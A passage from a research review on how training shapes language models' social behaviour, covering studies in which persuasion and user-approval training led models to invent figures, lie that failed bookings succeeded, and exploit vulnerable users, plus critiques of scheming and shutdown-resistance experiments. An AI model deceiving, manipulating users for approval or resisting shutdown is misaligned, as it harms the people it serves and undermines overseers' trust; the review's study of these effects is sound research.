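| Elections: invented figures | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: invented figures | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, and the same nine rose after rejection fine-tuning. But most of the harmful content was rare before and after training. The paper's summary reports relative increases, so Qwen's 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media was a rise from 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although they come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised misleading claims by only 5.7 per cent.

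Some of the checks were crude. The disinformation check flagged any number missing from the source, and the populism check flagged phrases such as "take back", which an honest candidate might use. Harm also did not always increase with success. Qwen's sales hardly improved after training, but it misled more often, while Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures.

The simulated audience, which included fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, may also have affected the results. When El and Zou described audience members only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, training still made the models more persuasive. Misleading sales claims again increased, by an average of 18 per cent, as did populist language, by 19 per cent. Invented figures in campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe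 acts fell slightly.

El and Zou also asked 38 people to choose between pitches that Llama wrote before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 per cent), close to the result in simulation. This is good evidence that the models had learned something that persuades people, though it is weaker than 925 independent choices would be, because only 38 people made them. None of the participants received a product, so they could not find out that a claim was false and complain. Real customers could, so they might punish deception even though simulated customers reward it.

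El and Zou never rewarded lying itself, but training made misleading pitches more common because the audience sometimes preferred them. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learns only from messages it has already written, so theirs must have been able to write such pitches from the start.

### Approval from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, to win approval from simulated users, who marked conversations with a thumbs up or down. In one setting, a ticket-booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users approved.

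The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave the others appropriate advice. It could do this even when the information did not describe them as gullible. A therapist also needs to notice who is vulnerable, but here the reward trained the model to use that ability to exploit people. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed little change because they did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

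Mixing in safety examples did not help much, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. In the booking setting, using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about successful bookings. But the trained model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

When the researchers let a trained model reason in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. We cannot tell from this whether concern for the user influenced the advice. People also give sincere but mistaken reasons for what they do, like the shoppers who never mentioned position as a reason for choosing their stockings.

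Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed some of them to reward harm, so the experiment does not show how often real feedback has this effect. It does show that a small minority of such users can be enough, and that a few rounds of training can override earlier safety training. The harmful behaviour also spread to other topics and often to other settings, so it was not just a response to particular prompts.

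### Training for a team or a partner

A reward for winning can also teach a model to cooperate, if it has teammates. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used games such as Werewolves, in which a hidden minority tries to escape detection by the majority. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate winning players and then rewarded it only for winning. Against a stronger model, Gemma-3-27B, its win rate in the three training games rose from 33 per cent before any training to 81 per cent. In three new games it rose from 39 to 54 per cent, but this gain was less reliable. When they repeated the training, the win rate in the new games reached 51 per cent and then fell to 38.

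The researchers report results for each side across all six games. Against Gemma, rewarding wins made the model better both at finding hidden players and at being one. Against an opponent it had not faced before, it won more often as part of the majority (57 per cent, up from 41), but its success as a hidden player stayed at 37.5 per cent. It seems to have learned ways of hiding that worked mainly on Gemma. The same reward that favoured concealment in hidden players led the model, when it was in the majority, to share private information more openly, check claims against public evidence and coordinate its votes.

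Researchers can also reward a model for its partner's success. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), agents trained on the sum of both players' payoffs cooperated, while agents given ordinary training exploited partners who let them. But this comparison used a game the agents had practised, and there is still little evidence that such a reward carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

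The clearest example of cooperation transferring to a new setting comes from training by imitation. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a larger model write arguments for cooperating in a team version of the prisoner's dilemma, and trained Qwen3-14B on them. They then put 100 copies of the trained model in a simulated world where each agent needed sugar and spice to survive and could break its word after agreeing to a trade. The trained agents completed a trade in 91.5 per cent of encounters, even though their instructions described every agent as an exploiter. Untrained copies with the same instructions did so in 21.6 per cent. About 85 per cent of the trained agents died of old age, while most of the untrained ones starved.

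The trained agents may have become cooperative, or they may have become worse at playing the exploiter. They also faced only copies of themselves. Hsing and colleagues had kept training examples that favoured cooperation whatever the opponent did, and left out those containing reasoning about retaliation. This selection could produce an unconditional cooperator, a type that did well in McNally's simulated populations only until defectors returned.

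*Social Priors* (2026) partly separates generosity from optimism. It gave models prosocial or antisocial training, then had them play a game in which they could send another player money in the hope of getting some back. Prosocial models generally sent more but also expected more in return, so they could simply have been more trusting. One family of models, OLMo, sent an unfamiliar person more after prosocial training ($3.40) than after antisocial training ($1.10), even though it expected slightly less back after the prosocial training ($12.60 rather than $13.20). Higher expectations therefore do not explain why it sent more.

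### What survives from pretraining

Later rewards can evidently redirect a model's social skill, but the change may not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that models are elastic, meaning further training tends to return them to their pretrained behaviour.

Their argument treats prediction as data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that a small amount of new data worsens a model's fit to each earlier collection at a rate inversely proportional to that collection's size. If the pretraining text is 1,000 times larger than the post-training data, the fit to the post-training data worsens about 1,000 times as fast. However, the proof assumes the model learned from all the data together, whereas real training comes in stages and the most recent stage may have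 an advantage.

Ji and colleagues saved copies of several models at successive points in fine-tuning. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one always gave a lower error than the reverse, though sometimes only barely (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In a second experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe or negative ones. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. Larger models, and those with more pretraining, also deteriorated faster at first.

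A spring returns to its old shape when released, but these models changed because the researchers pushed them in the opposite direction with unsafe or negative examples. The comparison would be more convincing if unrelated training had the same effect. Ji and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training, but that could be general forgetting rather than a return to an earlier state. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, suggests that the weakening comes mainly from examples the aligned model predicts badly.

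More pretraining does not always make its effects more durable. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that a small model pretrained for longer could perform worse after fine-tuning, because its parameters had become more sensitive to change and it lost more of its earlier abilities. That study measured abilities, while Ji and colleagues measured behaviour such as safety, so both findings could be right.

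An earlier stage may also persist because later training mostly selects among things the model can already do. Suppose a pretrained model finds a persuasive lie in 2 per cent of attempts, and training raises this to 60 per cent. The original model would have found at least one such lie in 100 attempts about 87 per cent of the time, so the ability only appears to be new. As He and colleagues note, researchers still disagree about whether rewarding correct results creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more common. They also cite a study in which rewarding small models for correct answers on mindreading tests improved their scores on those tests, but not on tests with a different structure.

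Ordinary post-training can change social behaviour without anyone intending it. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models before and after post-training in repeated games. Models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds, and post-training made this decline steeper in six of the seven families. Post-trained models also responded more strongly to the payoffs, with cooperation falling faster as it required giving up more. Post-training can also affect the capacity itself. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that post-training improved performance on false-belief tests overall, but that training for reasoning seemed to help with explicit questions about beliefs while worsening performance on other versions.

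### Habit, role or motive

Behaviour can change without a change in motive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Observers were impressed, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had unknowingly prompted his signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs repeatedly asking for an orange.

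Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming often make similar mistakes, relying on striking examples and lacking control conditions. In one study, models gave wrong answers after researchers told them to, which could mean only that they were following instructions. In others, researchers gave a model conflicting instructions, such as to finish its task at all costs and to let someone shut it down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. If a model also wavers between instructions that favour different desserts, its refusal to shut down is less sinister. A model may also be playing a part, as an actor can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone.

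They do not deny that models could scheme, and they accept that the capability alone creates some risk. Their objection that models only play roles is less reassuring if a role persists across situations. But we still need to know what produces the behaviour to predict when it will recur.

The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception without reference to intent. A system's output counts as deceptive if it gives someone a belief that differs from the system's own and leads them to act to the system's benefit. This definition helps identify harm, but some cases are still hard to classify. After training with text feedback, one of El and Zou's models described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. The model may have made a mistake, and training may then favour such mistakes because they help sell the product. To call the claim deceptive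 even in the survey's sense, we would need evidence that the model represented the material as unknown.

Before we attribute a motive to a model, we should at least expect its behaviour to persist when the wording and story change, and expect it to find another way to the same result when its usual one stops working. The model that talked people out of travelling is not a clear example, because the researchers filtered out harmful conversations throughout its training, and it could have learned to dissuade people as a habit. A better test would be to take a model that had already learned to lie about bookings, make that lie impossible, and see whether it found another way to win approval without further training.

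A motive should also affect behaviour when acting on it brings no advantage. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) examines the last round of repeated games, when the other player can no longer retaliate against defection. People typically cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of last rounds, but Anthropic's most capable models did so more than half the time. The paper takes this as a sign that the models value cooperation for its own sake. That is possible, but they may instead have continued a habit from earlier rounds or played the part of a decent person.

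Examining a model's internal activity can help identify its motives if researchers also test whether what they find affects its choices. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's internal activity when its instructions describe a generous or a selfish person, and tests whether the features that differ influence how much money it gives away. These features might represent the assigned roles rather than the model's own motives. They would be better evidence of a motive if they also predicted what the model did without such instructions, in situations unrelated to dividing money.

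### Reversing the order of training

None of these studies separates the effect of a skill's origin from the effect of later pressure. To do that, researchers could make many copies of one model and train half of them first to beat rivals and then to benefit partners. The other half would do the same exercises in reverse order. All the copies would then get the same final training that rewards neither, such as training in mathematics. Finally, researchers would test them on unfamiliar tasks, such as advising a customer or sharing credit for a report.

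If the copies that started with competition turned out more competitive, the first stage would have had the stronger effect, and if they turned out more cooperative, the later stage would have. If there was no difference, neither stage may have had a lasting effect, or the effects of coming first and coming last may have cancelled out. The experiment would therefore also need copies trained on only one kind of exercise and others trained on both kinds mixed together. The groups should be equally good at mindreading by the end, because a model that misjudges what a partner needs can look selfish.

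Nobody appears to have published this experiment, but several studies have reversed or varied other stages of training. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models to prefer helpful answers and then harmless ones, or the reverse. Training for helpfulness second reduced a measure of the preference for harmless answers by 24 per cent, while training for harmlessness second reduced the same measure for helpful answers by 69 per cent. Later training therefore weakened the earlier preference without erasing it, and the order affected how much survived. However, the models did not share a final stage of training, so the preference trained last always had an advantage.

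*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) applied the same training methods in two orders, but mostly used balanced data before the final stage, so the earlier stages did not favour one set of values. In *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), models that reached the same final training setting by different routes had different abilities, but one route involved twice as many training steps, which could explain the difference. Order mattered less in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), where models given the same text in different orders went through the same phases of learning but spent different amounts of time in each.

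Matching the copies may be difficult. According to *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), models that are equally accurate after different kinds of training can respond very differently to the same next stage. Models also retain traces of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on two sets of data, one after the other, then trained it to report which stage a name came from. It answered correctly for 79.8 per cent of names left out of this final training, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. We do not know whether such traces affect how models treat people.

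Even the proposed experiment would test origins only loosely, because a pretrained model is already capable of mindreading before either stage begins. A stricter version would start with untrained networks and have some first learn about other agents by competing with them and others by cooperating with them. Tice and colleagues came close to this design when they pretrained networks on different portrayals of AI and then gave them all the same post-training. But their texts differed in how well the AI systems they described behaved, not in whether the network learned mindreading to compete or to cooperate.

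### Whether competition can produce cooperative values

Competition can lead to cooperation, though the proposed experiment treats the two as opposites. A group whose members help one another can often beat individuals who do not, and it will last longer if it discourages cheating. On this view, values such as loyalty and fairness arose from competition, and AI systems competing with one another might acquire something similar.

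Some experiments support the first part of this argument. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), researchers trained agents against a wide variety of other players. The agents learned to adapt to each one, which also made them vulnerable to extortion, since a player that adapts can be pushed into making concessions. When both players could push each other into concessions, they moved towards cooperation without being rewarded for their partner's success.

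Competition does not always have this effect. *Evolving Deception* (2026) examined language-model agents that bid against each other and improved their strategies with experience. The agents sometimes deceived even when their instructions did not mention deception, and repeated competition made them deceive more. The difference may arise because extortion works only if the other player can respond, whereas a bidder who misleads a client may already have won the contract by the time anyone finds out.

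An agent that cooperates only because others could retaliate does not yet value cooperation itself. People may have come to care about honesty partly because they could not tell when a betrayal was safe. If so, an AI system that could tell would have less need to care. It might cooperate reliably with other powerful systems but have no reason to cooperate with people who could offer it little and could not punish it.

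Researchers could test this by letting agents compete until they cooperate, then pairing them with a partner that cannot retaliate, report them or refuse to deal with them again. Agents that had learned only to avoid retaliation should start to exploit this partner once they recognised how weak it was. If the agents instead kept treating it fairly across unfamiliar tasks, even when they did worse as a result, that would be much better evidence that competition had given them a cooperative motive.
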